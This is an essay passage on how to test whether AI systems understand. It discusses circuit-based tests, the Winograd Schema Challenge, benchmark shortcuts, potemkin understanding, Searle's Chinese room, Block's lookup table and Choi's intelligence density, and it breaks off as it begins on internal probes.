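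How practical it is to memorise the answers depends on the questions. If the inputs are steady, A, B and C have only eight combinations, so a system could store eight answers and get every forward question right. If the three inputs can change every second for ten seconds, there are 2^30 possible histories, or just over a billion, and memorising an answer for each is much less practical than working out how the circuit behaves.

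In a simplified version of Bieger and Thórisson's test of goal achievement, the system controls A and B but can only watch C. It has to make X equal 1 at second 10 without ever switching A and B on together. A system that understands the circuit can plan backwards from the goal. X at second 10 depends on the final gate's inputs at second 8, exactly one of which must be 1. C's signal takes three seconds to reach that gate, so the system needs to use the value of C at second 5. If C was 0 then, the system should switch on either A or B at second 8. If C was 1, it should leave both off. The task can become impossible if C's delay is very short and an opponent controls C, because the system would see the opponent's move too late to respond. A system can pass this kind of test through its actions, even if it can't put its plan into words.

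An explanation has to pick out the causes that matter. Suppose A has been 1 for an hour, C is 0, and Y changes to 1 just after B does. A system that can explain the change should mention B rather than list the state of every wire. The tester can then ask for more detail, down to the gates and the electronics inside them, to find the limits of the system's model.

(Re)creation means building the phenomenon, or at least a model that leaves no part of it unexplained. Bieger and Thórisson quote the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand". A tester might ask for an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, but supply only an AND gate and three NOT gates. The solution is to reverse both inputs with NOT gates and feed them into the AND gate, which then outputs 1 only if both original inputs were 0. The last NOT gate reverses that result. A system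 that has only memorised the usual wiring of an OR gate can't reproduce that wiring here, because it requires different parts.

A wrong answer to any of these questions doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose a system sees the outputs 10 and answers that A and B must be on. Its model of the circuit may be faulty, or the model may be correct but the system can't reason backwards or assumes that it may give only one answer. The tester can check the model by asking the forward question for each of the three possible pairs. If the system correctly answers 10 every time, it knows how the circuit behaves, and the error has another cause. This is why Bieger and Thórisson recommend testing a phenomenon part by part. A single test of everything would not show which part of the understanding was missing.

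They accept that a system without understanding might pass one or two of the tests, but think it unlikely to pass all four. That is plausible for an unfamiliar circuit, but many textbooks explain the full adder and how to build it, and a language model may have read a lot of them. The tests therefore depend heavily on the unusual delays, which make the circuit one that no textbook describes.

Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, proposes a comparable list. On his account, a machine understands a statement to the degree that it can check the statement, connect it to what the machine already holds, derive consequences from it, act on it and "delimit" it. Delimiting means reporting the limits of the machine's knowledge and refusing questions that fall outside them. A tester could check for this with the circuit by asking for X without giving the value of C, in which case the right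 answer is that X cannot be determined.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The hardest trial for a test of understanding is a machine that passes it. Neither proposal has faced this, but the Winograd Schema Challenge has. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011, and it is named after Terry Winograd, who published the first example in 1972. The questions come in pairs that differ by only a word or two. In the best-known pair, the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" is followed by the question "What is too big?" The answer is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", the answer is the suitcase.

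In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", grammar doesn't settle whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Always choosing the same noun doesn't work either, because the answer changes when "big" is replaced with "small". Hector Levesque also wanted questions that nobody could answer by counting which words tend to appear together. With Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, he gave a bad example in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant. That question is too easy because pills can't be pregnant. Trophies and suitcases can both be big or small, so a system seemed to need some knowledge of how objects fit into containers.

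Levesque offered the challenge as an alternative to Turing's imitation game, in which a program might get through a conversation by joking and evading questions. He claimed that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly would very probably be thinking in the full sense that people do.

The challenge looked very hard for some years. In a 2016 competition that offered $25,000 for reaching 90%, the best program got 58%. Then researchers turned to language models. In 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and had neural networks calculate which version was more probable, the one in which the trophy is too big or the one in which the suitcase is. Their best combination of networks got 63.7% on a standard set of 273 questions. A year later, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues published WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar questions.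 After further training on these, a language model scored 90.1% on the original challenge.

Hardly anyone concluded that the model thought like a person. In "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" (2022), Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, agreed that machines had beaten the test but denied that this solved the problem of common sense.

Other researchers had found faults in the questions. Paul Trichelair and colleagues judged that simple word associations gave away the answers to about 13.5% of the 273. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, a word associated with roofs more than with fallen trees. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave a model credit only if it got both twins right. Popular language models with no special training on such questions then did no better than chance.

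This can look like changing the standard after the fact, because Levesque had said in advance what a pass would mean and researchers withdrew the claim once machines had passed. They had a good reason, since a system that understands how trophies fit into suitcases should get both twin sentences right, but that reason applies only to the models they examined. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 got 87.5% on WinoGrande, where people get about 94%, and the failures of earlier models are a poor guide to how it did so. It would have been fairer to announce the stricter scoring before any system had passed, so that the same rule applied to all of them.

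### Shortcuts

The question about the roof contains a shortcut, because its wording gives away the answer. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao described a classic case in 2019. They studied how BERT, an early language model from Google, performed on a test about arguments. Each question gives a claim and a reason, and the model has to choose which of two statements connects them. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

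In its best run, BERT got 77%, only three points below people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao found this suspiciously good and checked whether the wording gave away the answers. When the word "not" appeared in only one of the two statements, that statement was right 61% of the time. They also gave BERT the two statements without the claim or the reason. Nobody can judge whether a statement connects a reason to a claim without seeing both, yet BERT got up to 71%.

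They then added a mirror image of every question. In the Google example, the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the reason stays the same, and the right and wrong statements swap places. Every word now appears equally often in right and wrong statements, so the word "not" no longer helps to identify the right one. BERT's best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. The original 77% was therefore not evidence of understanding, although BERT may have understood something about arguments that the test didn't detect.

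Mirrored questions work well against clues in the wording, but only against the kinds that somebody has thought of.

### Potemkin understanding

Even an exam without shortcuts covers only a few uses of a concept. Ananya points out in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that people who say a model understands something often rely on its average accuracy on such tests. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what justifies inferring from a few correct answers that someone understands the whole concept. They think the inference is justified for people because human misunderstandings are few and predictable. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a couple of questions will expose the mistake.

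They state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who gets the keystone questions right must have understood the concept. The table gives a toy example in which people can misunderstand haikus in only two ways.

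| Idea of a haiku | Is a 5-8-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 6-6-5 poem a haiku? |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | No | No |
| Three lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | Yes | No |
| Any three-line poem | Yes | Yes |
| Any text of 17 syllables | No | Yes |

If people only ever have one of the ideas in the top three rows, the 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because only those who understand haikus will reject it. Suppose a language model has the idea in the bottom row instead. It also rejects the 5-8-5 poem, because the poem has 18 syllables, but it accepts the 6-6-5 poem. The model passes a test that would be enough to show understanding in a person, yet it doesn't understand haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress visitors. They conclude that a human exam is a valid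 test for models if models can misunderstand concepts only in the ways people can.

The Rasch model requires something different, that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. The questions that are hard for people could also be hard for the model in the bottom row, even if its idea of haikus is one that no person has.

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by using definitions as keystones, assuming that people who can clearly define a concept can also use it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy.

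The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model did so, it also had to classify examples of the concept, generate an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

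The potemkin rate is the share of these further questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, where guessing gets half the answers right, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate so that a value of 1 means the model did no better than chance.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | About 28% |
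| Generating an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |

Results varied widely around the averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when generating examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to generate an example from game theory. Each model generated only one example per concept, so the results for individual models are rough.

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised tests that a model grades itself. In one, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether its own text was an example. Nine models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, which the researchers doubled to give an "incoherence" score of 0.22. Scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that some models have conflicting ideas of the same concept, not just a consistent mistaken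 one.

The other self-graded test began with a question from MMLU, the collection of exam questions. If the model answered correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. It also graded versions of those answers to which it had deliberately added a subtle error. In one case, a model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Overall, about 31% of the grades were wrong, which gives a doubled rate of 0.62.

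Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, because it misses cases where a model makes a mistake and then approves it. But it is a lower bound only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. A badly written question, a slip in arithmetic or a "subtle error" that isn't really an error would also produce a disagreement.

### Objections to the potemkin study

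The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove that a person understands. It also criticises the lack of a human comparison group. Both points are fair. Without results from people, nobody knows how much of the 28% or 40% is peculiar to machines. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that no person who understood the concept would fail in some of these ways, and their examples are convincing, though they were chosen to make that point.

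The post's objection to doubling also has some merit, since many readers will take 0.55 to mean that the models got more than half of the classifications wrong. But the post mistakenly halves the rates for generating and editing too, which Mancoridis and colleagues never doubled.

They anticipated the objection that a definition alone is too weak a keystone. In a further analysis, they required a correct definition and several correct classifications, then checked whether the model could answer ten more questions correctly. The extra requirements helped only modestly. But ten correct answers is a strict standard, because a system that gets each question right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time if the questions are independent.

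Some of the tasks also require more than understanding the concept. One asked for a table of payoffs for a game with three options per player, a set number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. A person who understands Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake, especially without paper. This objection applies less to the classification results, where an error rate of 28% after a correct definition is still striking.

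No one seems to have published a rerun of the 32-concept benchmark on models from 2026. The closest study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), ran a larger set of self-graded tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It used 491 concepts and a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. The incoherence result from 2025 is 0.78 on the same scale, halfway between the two. The two studies used different concepts and mostly different models, so the comparison doesn't measure progress, but it gives no sign that the problem has gone away.

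In another of their tests, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer it. The average score was only 0.40, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from chance. In medical cases, however, the more consistent models were more likely to repeat answers that doctors had confirmed were wrong. A system can apply a wrong idea consistently, so consistency does not show that its answers are right.

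*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) reports problems even with recognising definitions. The researchers took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by removing a phrase or replacing key words. Most of the five models they tested, which included GPT-5.2, caught the false definitions but also rejected many of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite fault and often accepted a definition after noticing a problem with it. Some rejections may be reasonable, since an expert might also find a standard's wording too loose. But testers need both correct and incorrect examples, because a model that called every definition wrong would get a perfect score on the false ones.

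### Comparing people and machines fairly

A control group helps only if the people and the machine take the same test under comparable conditions. Researchers reported that language models did worse than people at matching verbs to nouns in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. In 2022, Andrew Lampinen gave a language model a few examples first, and it did better than the people.

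Psychologists would describe this as a gap between performance and competence. By "competence" they mean an underlying ability, whereas definitions of AGI use the word in almost the opposite sense, for what observers can see a system do. A nervous musician may play badly (performance) without having lost the ability to play well (competence). In "Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons" (2020), Chaz Firestone argued that researchers who compare people with machines often overlook this gap. He recommended giving machines human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or adapting the task to each so that it tests the same ability.

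Zhou and Firestone found that at least part of the apparent difference between how people and image-recognition programs see comes from the task. The programs sometimes label a meaningless pattern as a familiar object, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer that the pattern only resembles the object. When the researchers gave people a similarly restricted choice, between a program's label and a random one, people picked the program's label much more often than chance would predict.

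The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two kinds of anthropocentric bias. The first is to assume that a model lacks an ability because it fails a test. The failure may instead come from an awkwardly posed question, too little room for intermediate steps, or interference between processes inside the model. The second is to dismiss a model's success because the model works differently from a person. If a model adds numbers by a method that no person uses, but the method works for all numbers, it would be odd to deny that the model can add.

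This is a good warning for potemkin studies, because an error that no person would make isn't necessarily worse than a human one. Likewise, anyone who wants a definition of AGI to mention process needs a reason to think that an unfamiliar process will fail somewhere, beyond the fact that it is unfamiliar. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues consider tests that look only at behaviour the fairest way to compare people with machines, although they think that looking inside a system can help to assess understanding.

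Charity towards machines can also go too far. If a defender can blame every failure on performance rather than a lack of understanding, no result will count against a model. Testers can prevent this by removing the supposed obstacle and repeating the test.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether language models can apply what they can state about other people's knowledge. In one story from SimpleToM, one of its benchmarks, a shopper picks up a can of crisps without knowing that they are mouldy. Models can usually say that she doesn't know, but they often fail to infer that she will pay for the can as normal. One version of Llama, Meta's language model, correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge but only 27.5% of those that required applying it. Across models, the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. Extra help in the prompt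 or further training closed part of the gap, so some of the failures didn't come from a missing ability.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for such gaps. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the facts without connecting them to its choice of action. The book also mentions evidence that models use a shortcut, tending to give the answer to a well-known puzzle about a mistaken belief when a story resembles it, even if the character in the story knows the truth. People have gaps too, since many know the rules of chess but can't play a few moves through in their heads.

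A model that succeeds only with help may or may not understand, depending on the definition. It does not meet Moore and Newell's definition, which requires a system to use knowledge whenever it is appropriate, but it may still have many of the abilities on Hills' list. Separate scores with and without help would show this difference, which a single score would not.

### A better test and what it costs

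Suppose testers want to find out whether a system understands drawing balls from a bag without putting them back. Before any system sees the questions, they should write down what someone who understands this can do, and which results would count as failure. After that, they could proceed like this:

1. Write the questions in small sets. Within a set, some changes should alter the answer, such as adding a blue ball, and others should not, such as using a bigger bag. Give credit only for a completely correct set.
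2. Include all four of Bieger and Thórisson's kinds of test. Ask for a prediction, a choice of bag that gives the best chance of winning a bet, an explanation of a result, and a new bag with a given chance of two reds. Add some questions that nobody could answer from the information given.
3. Hide part of each question and see whether systems can still answer. If they can, look for a shortcut.
4. Give the questions to people who can define the concept, with the same instructions, examples, time and tools as the system.
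5. When a system fails, try again with worked examples or more room for calculation, and report both results.

Strict scoring penalises carelessness as well as misunderstanding. Someone who gets 95% of individual questions right will complete only about 81% of sets of four. The human results show how often to expect careless errors from people who understand the subject.

The test also needs a lot of questions. Measuring an accuracy of around 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 independent questions. Four kinds of test on each of 32 concepts would therefore take 32,000 questions, and if 30 people answered each one, the testers would have to collect and mark 960,000 answers. Mancoridis and colleagues used a little over 3,000 labelled answers for all seven of their models, which helps to explain why they had so few for each concept.

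Testers can save money by covering fewer concepts or accepting wider margins of error, but then they can claim less about understanding in general. They also have to keep replacing published questions, and outsiders can't check private ones for the kind of mistake Niven and Kao found.

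## Whether behaviour alone could ever be enough

Better questions make a behavioural test harder to pass without understanding. But in two well-known arguments from the early 1980s, philosophers concluded that no set of questions could establish whether a system understands, even with unlimited money and perfect marking. One argument is about a man in a locked room and the other is about an enormous table of answers. People often treat them as the same argument because both describe something that gives all the right answers and understands nothing. However, the two philosophers object to different things, and this affects what a definition of AGI could require.

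### Searle's Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people would infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could make similar inferences using stored information about restaurants, and supporters of what Searle called strong AI said that it literally understood the stories.

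Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room, using a rule book in English to choose which Chinese symbols to send out in response to the ones that come in. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes, and doesn't know that the incoming ones are stories and questions or that the ones he sends out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He also receives stories in English and answers questions about them in the ordinary way. From outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

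In a version from 2010, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes, the argument has three premises:

1. A program is purely formal, or syntactic. It specifies what to do with symbols, whatever they mean.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics. A belief about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.

It follows that running a program is not enough by itself to have a mind. The first premise is close to a definition, and the second is hard to deny about people. The room is meant to support the third, since the man in it has everything a program could give a computer and still doesn't understand Chinese.

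Searle thought machines could think, because he regarded brains as machines, and he left open whether Martians made of different materials might understand things. He thought brains produce understanding through their biology, so an artificial system would need equivalent causal powers, which no program could supply. He also accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English stories well, French ones less well and German ones less still. But he thought a programmed computer's understanding of a story was zero, like an adding machine's.

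### The systems and robot replies

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The system would then contain nothing that isn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some people respond that he would contain two subsystems, one of which understands Chinese. Searle objects that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only which shapes follow which. The only reason to say that the Chinese subsystem understands is that its answers are right, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

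That objection is fair, but Searle also relies on the disputed assumption that if anything in the man understood Chinese, the man would too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases that make this less obvious. In 1948 Turing wrote about a chess program that a person could carry out on paper. The person might not know that the symbols were chess moves, but an opponent would still seem to be facing a chess player. In 1984 the philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that together they understood English. Both cases suggest that the man's ignorance is weaker evidence than Searle thought, though neither shows that the room understands Chinese.

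In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so its symbols are connected to the world. Searle says anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others move the arms, but he doesn't know this and just keeps matching shapes. His position is stricter than Bender and Koller's. They thought the octopus lacked a connection between words and things, but Searle thinks a camera adds no understanding if a program handles whatever it sends.

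Another reply involves a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and has a man turn the valves according to a book. He thinks neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the simulation has copied the wrong things about the brain. He compares it to a computer simulation of lactation, which nobody expects to produce milk. But a computer that simulates someone doing a sum does produce the answer, and Searle's critics can say that understanding is more like doing a sum than producing milk.

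Searle accepted behaviour as evidence of a mind. If a robot behaved just like a person and nobody knew how it worked, he thought it would be rational, even irresistible, to suppose that it had a mind. Learning that a program explained everything the robot did would remove the reason for supposing so. When critics asked how he knew that other people understand anything, he replied that his argument was about what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

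### Block's table of conversations

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against defining intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to anything anyone might say, a definition close in spirit to Turing's test. By "intelligence" Block means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else.

In an hour, people can type only a finite number of different conversations. Block imagines a large team that lists every one in which the second speaker responds sensibly, and a machine that stores the list. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine can continue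 like this for the whole hour, whatever the interrogator types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once people learn his method, his games are no evidence that he is a brilliant player. The machine's fault is that it only searches an enormous memory, not that it copies people. Block thinks the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

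This rules out much less than it may seem to, because Block says that Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours could still be intelligent. He requires some "richness" in the processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much about what that is.

### One kind of process or any program

Suppose a lookup table, a program and a student give identical answers to every question about drawing balls from a bag. The table stores the answers, the program calculates them from a general rule, and the student thinks them through. Block would say the table has no intelligence but the program might have some, while Searle would say neither the table nor the program understands anything.

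Searle thinks no formal principles would be enough for understanding, because a person could follow any of them and still not understand. He denies that his argument is about machines that give the same answers by following different formal principles. Block, by contrast, holds that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, so someone can accept his argument and reject Searle's.

### Whether the table has to be possible

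Nobody could build Block's machine. Block considers a rough estimate in which an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, with 10^15 meaningful possibilities for each. That makes 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014) calculates how long a test such a machine could pass, given how much information a region of space can hold and how quickly a signal can cross it. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (Shieber 2015) puts the limit at a few seconds. If this is right, anything that keeps up a sensible conversation for an hour must be doing something other than looking up complete conversations.

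Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If someone defined a genuine banknote as one that no bank clerk would reject, the idea of a perfect forgery would refute the definition, even if no forger were skilful enough to make one. Block is right about definitions, but the claim that no system could reach the competences of AGI without understanding is about what is possible in our world, so a lookup table that physics rules out is not a counterexample.

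Other critics question the thought experiment itself. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the table must be exhaustive, not dependent on vaguely imagined tricks, and must not come from sentient beings acting out responses to every possible input. Aunt Bertha's scriptwriters seem to break the second rule, since they thought about each answer in advance. The table that appears by accident avoids this problem but makes the example even stranger.

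*Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues that the machine's internal process, rather than its linguistic behaviour, is what makes it unintelligent. One possible difference in behaviour is that a table made last year can't produce sensible replies about this morning's news. Block answers that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe wouldn't know the news either. Another is that a table made for an hour's conversation runs out after an hour. Block points out that people don't last for ever either, and that no human could pass a test that lasted 500 years. A critic may say that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got tired or bored. There seems to be a good reply to this, which is that the critic is now distinguishing a person's ability to use language from memory and motivation, and so is talking about internal mechanisms, as Block wanted.

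Shieber accepts that passing a Turing test doesn't logically imply the extra conditions philosophers place on intelligence, but he argues that the test can still reveal whether a system meets them. A long conversation could then be good evidence of intelligence, even if intelligence isn't defined as the ability to hold one.

However, the physical limit rules out only complete tables. Block describes other machines that might behave like a person without thinking. One would predict what someone would type by calculating the movement of every particle in their body. Another is a robot containing a very small person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing somebody's psychology. When the robot hears "Who is your favourite philosopher?", this person works out from the manual that the right noise to make is "Heraclitus". Neither machine need run out of answers as the conversation gets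 longer. Block says only that they are arguably unintelligent, and he admits that this part of his case is incomplete.

He also suggests a more practical machine that combines a fairly small table with a bag of tricks. It might do as well as a person who got bored and stopped paying attention. This is closer to the usual worry about language models, that they store some answers and use shortcuts for others.

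### Choi's intelligence density

Since a table can match a general rule on any finite set of questions, one could compare how much each has to store. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns this into a ratio that he calls intelligence density:

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

Here S is a system and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one hardly helps to describe the other. C(S) is the length in bits of a full description of the system, including its stored data but not the working memory it uses while calculating. Choi's examples take the logarithm to base 2.

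He applies the formula to a table that stores one 100-word response for every possible 100-word conversation in a language with 10,000 words:

1. There are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible conversations, so N is 10^400 if each response counts as a separate output.
2. The logarithm of N is about 1,329.
3. Choosing one word out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so a response of 100 words takes about 1,329 bits.
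4. Storing all the responses takes 1,329 × 10^400 bits, or about 10^403.
5. The density is 1,329 divided by 1,329 × 10^400, which is 10^−400.

This arithmetic is correct. The two figures of 1,329 cancel, so the density is 1/N, which falls as the table covers more conversations. In practice many responses would be the same, which would lower the density further.

Choi makes two slips elsewhere that don't affect his argument. He gives the storage as 10^400 bits and says this exceeds the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe by a factor of 10^320. With the correct storage, the factor is 10^323. He also gives the density of a multiplication table for numbers up to 100 as 0.00005, but by his own figures it is 0.00019.

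His other main comparison is between a circuit and a general procedure for addition. The full adder that Bieger and Thórisson used in their tests adds three binary digits. Adding longer numbers takes a longer chain of full adders, with eight for two 8-bit numbers and 64 for two 64-bit numbers. The procedure that children learn, adding one column at a time and carrying, stays the same for numbers of any length.

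There are 2^(2n) pairs of n-bit numbers. Choi's N is the number of these pairs, so log N is 2n for every method of adding. For illustration, the table below uses assumed lengths of 50 bits for a description of one full adder and 400 bits for a description of the general procedure.

| Method | Density for 8-bit numbers | Density for 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0.00003 | 6 × 10^−39 |
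| Circuit built for that length | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| General procedure | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The circuit and the procedure have the same density for 8-bit numbers, so a single value doesn't distinguish them. Choi therefore looks at the trend, and says a system knows a domain if the number of independent outputs grows without limit while the system's description stays the same length. By this definition, the table memorises addition, the circuit computes it without knowing it, and the procedure knows it.

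The verdict on the circuit is hard to accept as a judgement about understanding. An engineer could take a single full adder, feed it one pair of digits at a time and pass the carry back in. This device adds numbers of any length, so it counts as knowing addition under Choi's definition, while a chain of 64 identical adders does not. The only difference is that the device repeats the same step in one place, while the chain performs it once in each of 64 places. The device also qualifies only because Choi treats the memory that holds the digits as external. If that memory counted as part of the system, the system's description would grow with the length of the numbers.

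### What the density leaves open

The density depends on how one describes the system. Describing each number in a neural network with 32 bits instead of 16 halves the density. Choi also treats a brain described by its synapses and its speech as a different system from the same brain described by its molecules and the proteins they form. He considers this dependence appropriate, and points out that doubling the length of a description doesn't change whether the density keeps rising.

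The choice of domain is a bigger difficulty, because the test needs something that can grow without limit. Numbers can always get longer, but it is unclear what would grow in a test of whether someone understands why the First World War broke out. For language models, Choi uses the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a model has generated, but a longer text does not necessarily show that the model can handle a wider range of questions.

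The density also does not measure whether the answers are right. A program that adds columns but always forgets to carry would have much the same density as one that adds correctly. Choi intends this, since he treats correctness as a separate question that depends on the domain, but it means someone still has to check the answers.

Choi didn't measure any real systems. He classifies language models and human brains as knowing their domains because each has a fixed description and can produce more and more outputs. He also notes that no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, which his definition of independence relies on. He suggests a practical test that is still behavioural but examines more than the final answer. A tester could ask for something too large for the system to have stored, such as the product of two 50-digit numbers, and check whether each step of the working follows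 from the previous one by a short, regular rule.

A system that passed Choi's test would only know its domain, because Choi reserves the word "understanding" for the way a system acquires procedures or adapts them to new domains. He leaves that to later work, but suggests that Legg and Hutter's formula could measure understanding in this sense because it covers performance across many environments. His own measure is closer to the idea that understanding means having a compact model. It gives higher scores to systems that do a lot with a short description, but it doesn't test whether the description captures the structure of the subject.

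Choi also claims to refute Searle's third premise wherever answers can be right or wrong. A Chinese speaker could ask the man in the room about sums of any size, and no finite rule book could list them all, so the book must contain general procedures. This is a good argument against treating the room as a lookup table, but Searle allowed the book to contain any program. Choi then defines meaning in such domains as choosing the right functions and applying them in the right order. The premise fails under that definition, but Searle could reply that the man in the room does this too. Choi accepts that his account of what makes a mental state about something competes with Searle's rather than refuting it on its own terms.

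### What evidence could answer each argument

Evidence about how a system produces its answers could answer Block's objection, and some of that evidence is available without looking inside the system. Choi takes a language model to have about 10^12 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, enough to store about 12 billion uncompressed responses of 100 words. Block's table of conversations would need 10^400 responses, so a model of this size can't be a complete table. But it could still be looking up the answers to a particular benchmark, because 12 billion responses would cover a lot of exam questions.

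Testers can use new questions to investigate whether a model relies on stored answers, and researchers can use mechanistic interpretability to look for the computation that produces an answer. If they found that a model calculated its answers with a general procedure, Block's example would no longer be a reason to dismiss those answers. This wouldn't show that the model was intelligent, because Block never said which processes are sufficient for intelligence. A definition of AGI could still take his point into account by adding a pass-or-fail requirement that a system reach a stated level of performance without relying mainly on stored answers.

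The same discovery would make no difference to Searle, because a person could carry out by hand any procedure the researchers found without knowing what the symbols meant. Further tests would only add evidence about behaviour, and further work on the network's computations would only describe the program in more detail. Searle would want to know whether the hardware has the causal powers of a brain. He says that which materials could have those powers is an empirical question, but he doesn't say which properties of the brain matter or how to detect them in anything else.

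Neuroscientists might one day find out which physical processes accompany understanding in people. They would then have to decide whether a chip that shared some of those processes shared enough of them, and on Searle's view they couldn't settle this by asking the chip questions. A definition of AGI that included his requirement would exclude any system whose abilities came entirely from its program, without testing it. If Searle is right about what understanding is, this would be correct, but it would rest on his philosophical argument rather than on any measurement.

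## Looking for understanding inside the system

Block's objection is about the process that produces an answer, and researchers can examine that process more closely in a neural network than in a brain. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, changes them layer by layer, and converts the final list into an output. Anyone with full access to the network can record all these numbers, alter any of them and rerun the network. It is harder to work out what the numbers represent and whether the answer depends on them.

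### Finding a representation and testing it

Suppose a language model gets the question about a bag of three red balls and two blue ones, and researchers want to know whether it keeps track of how many red balls are left after the first draw. They can start with a probe, a simple formula for reading a fact from a network's internal state:

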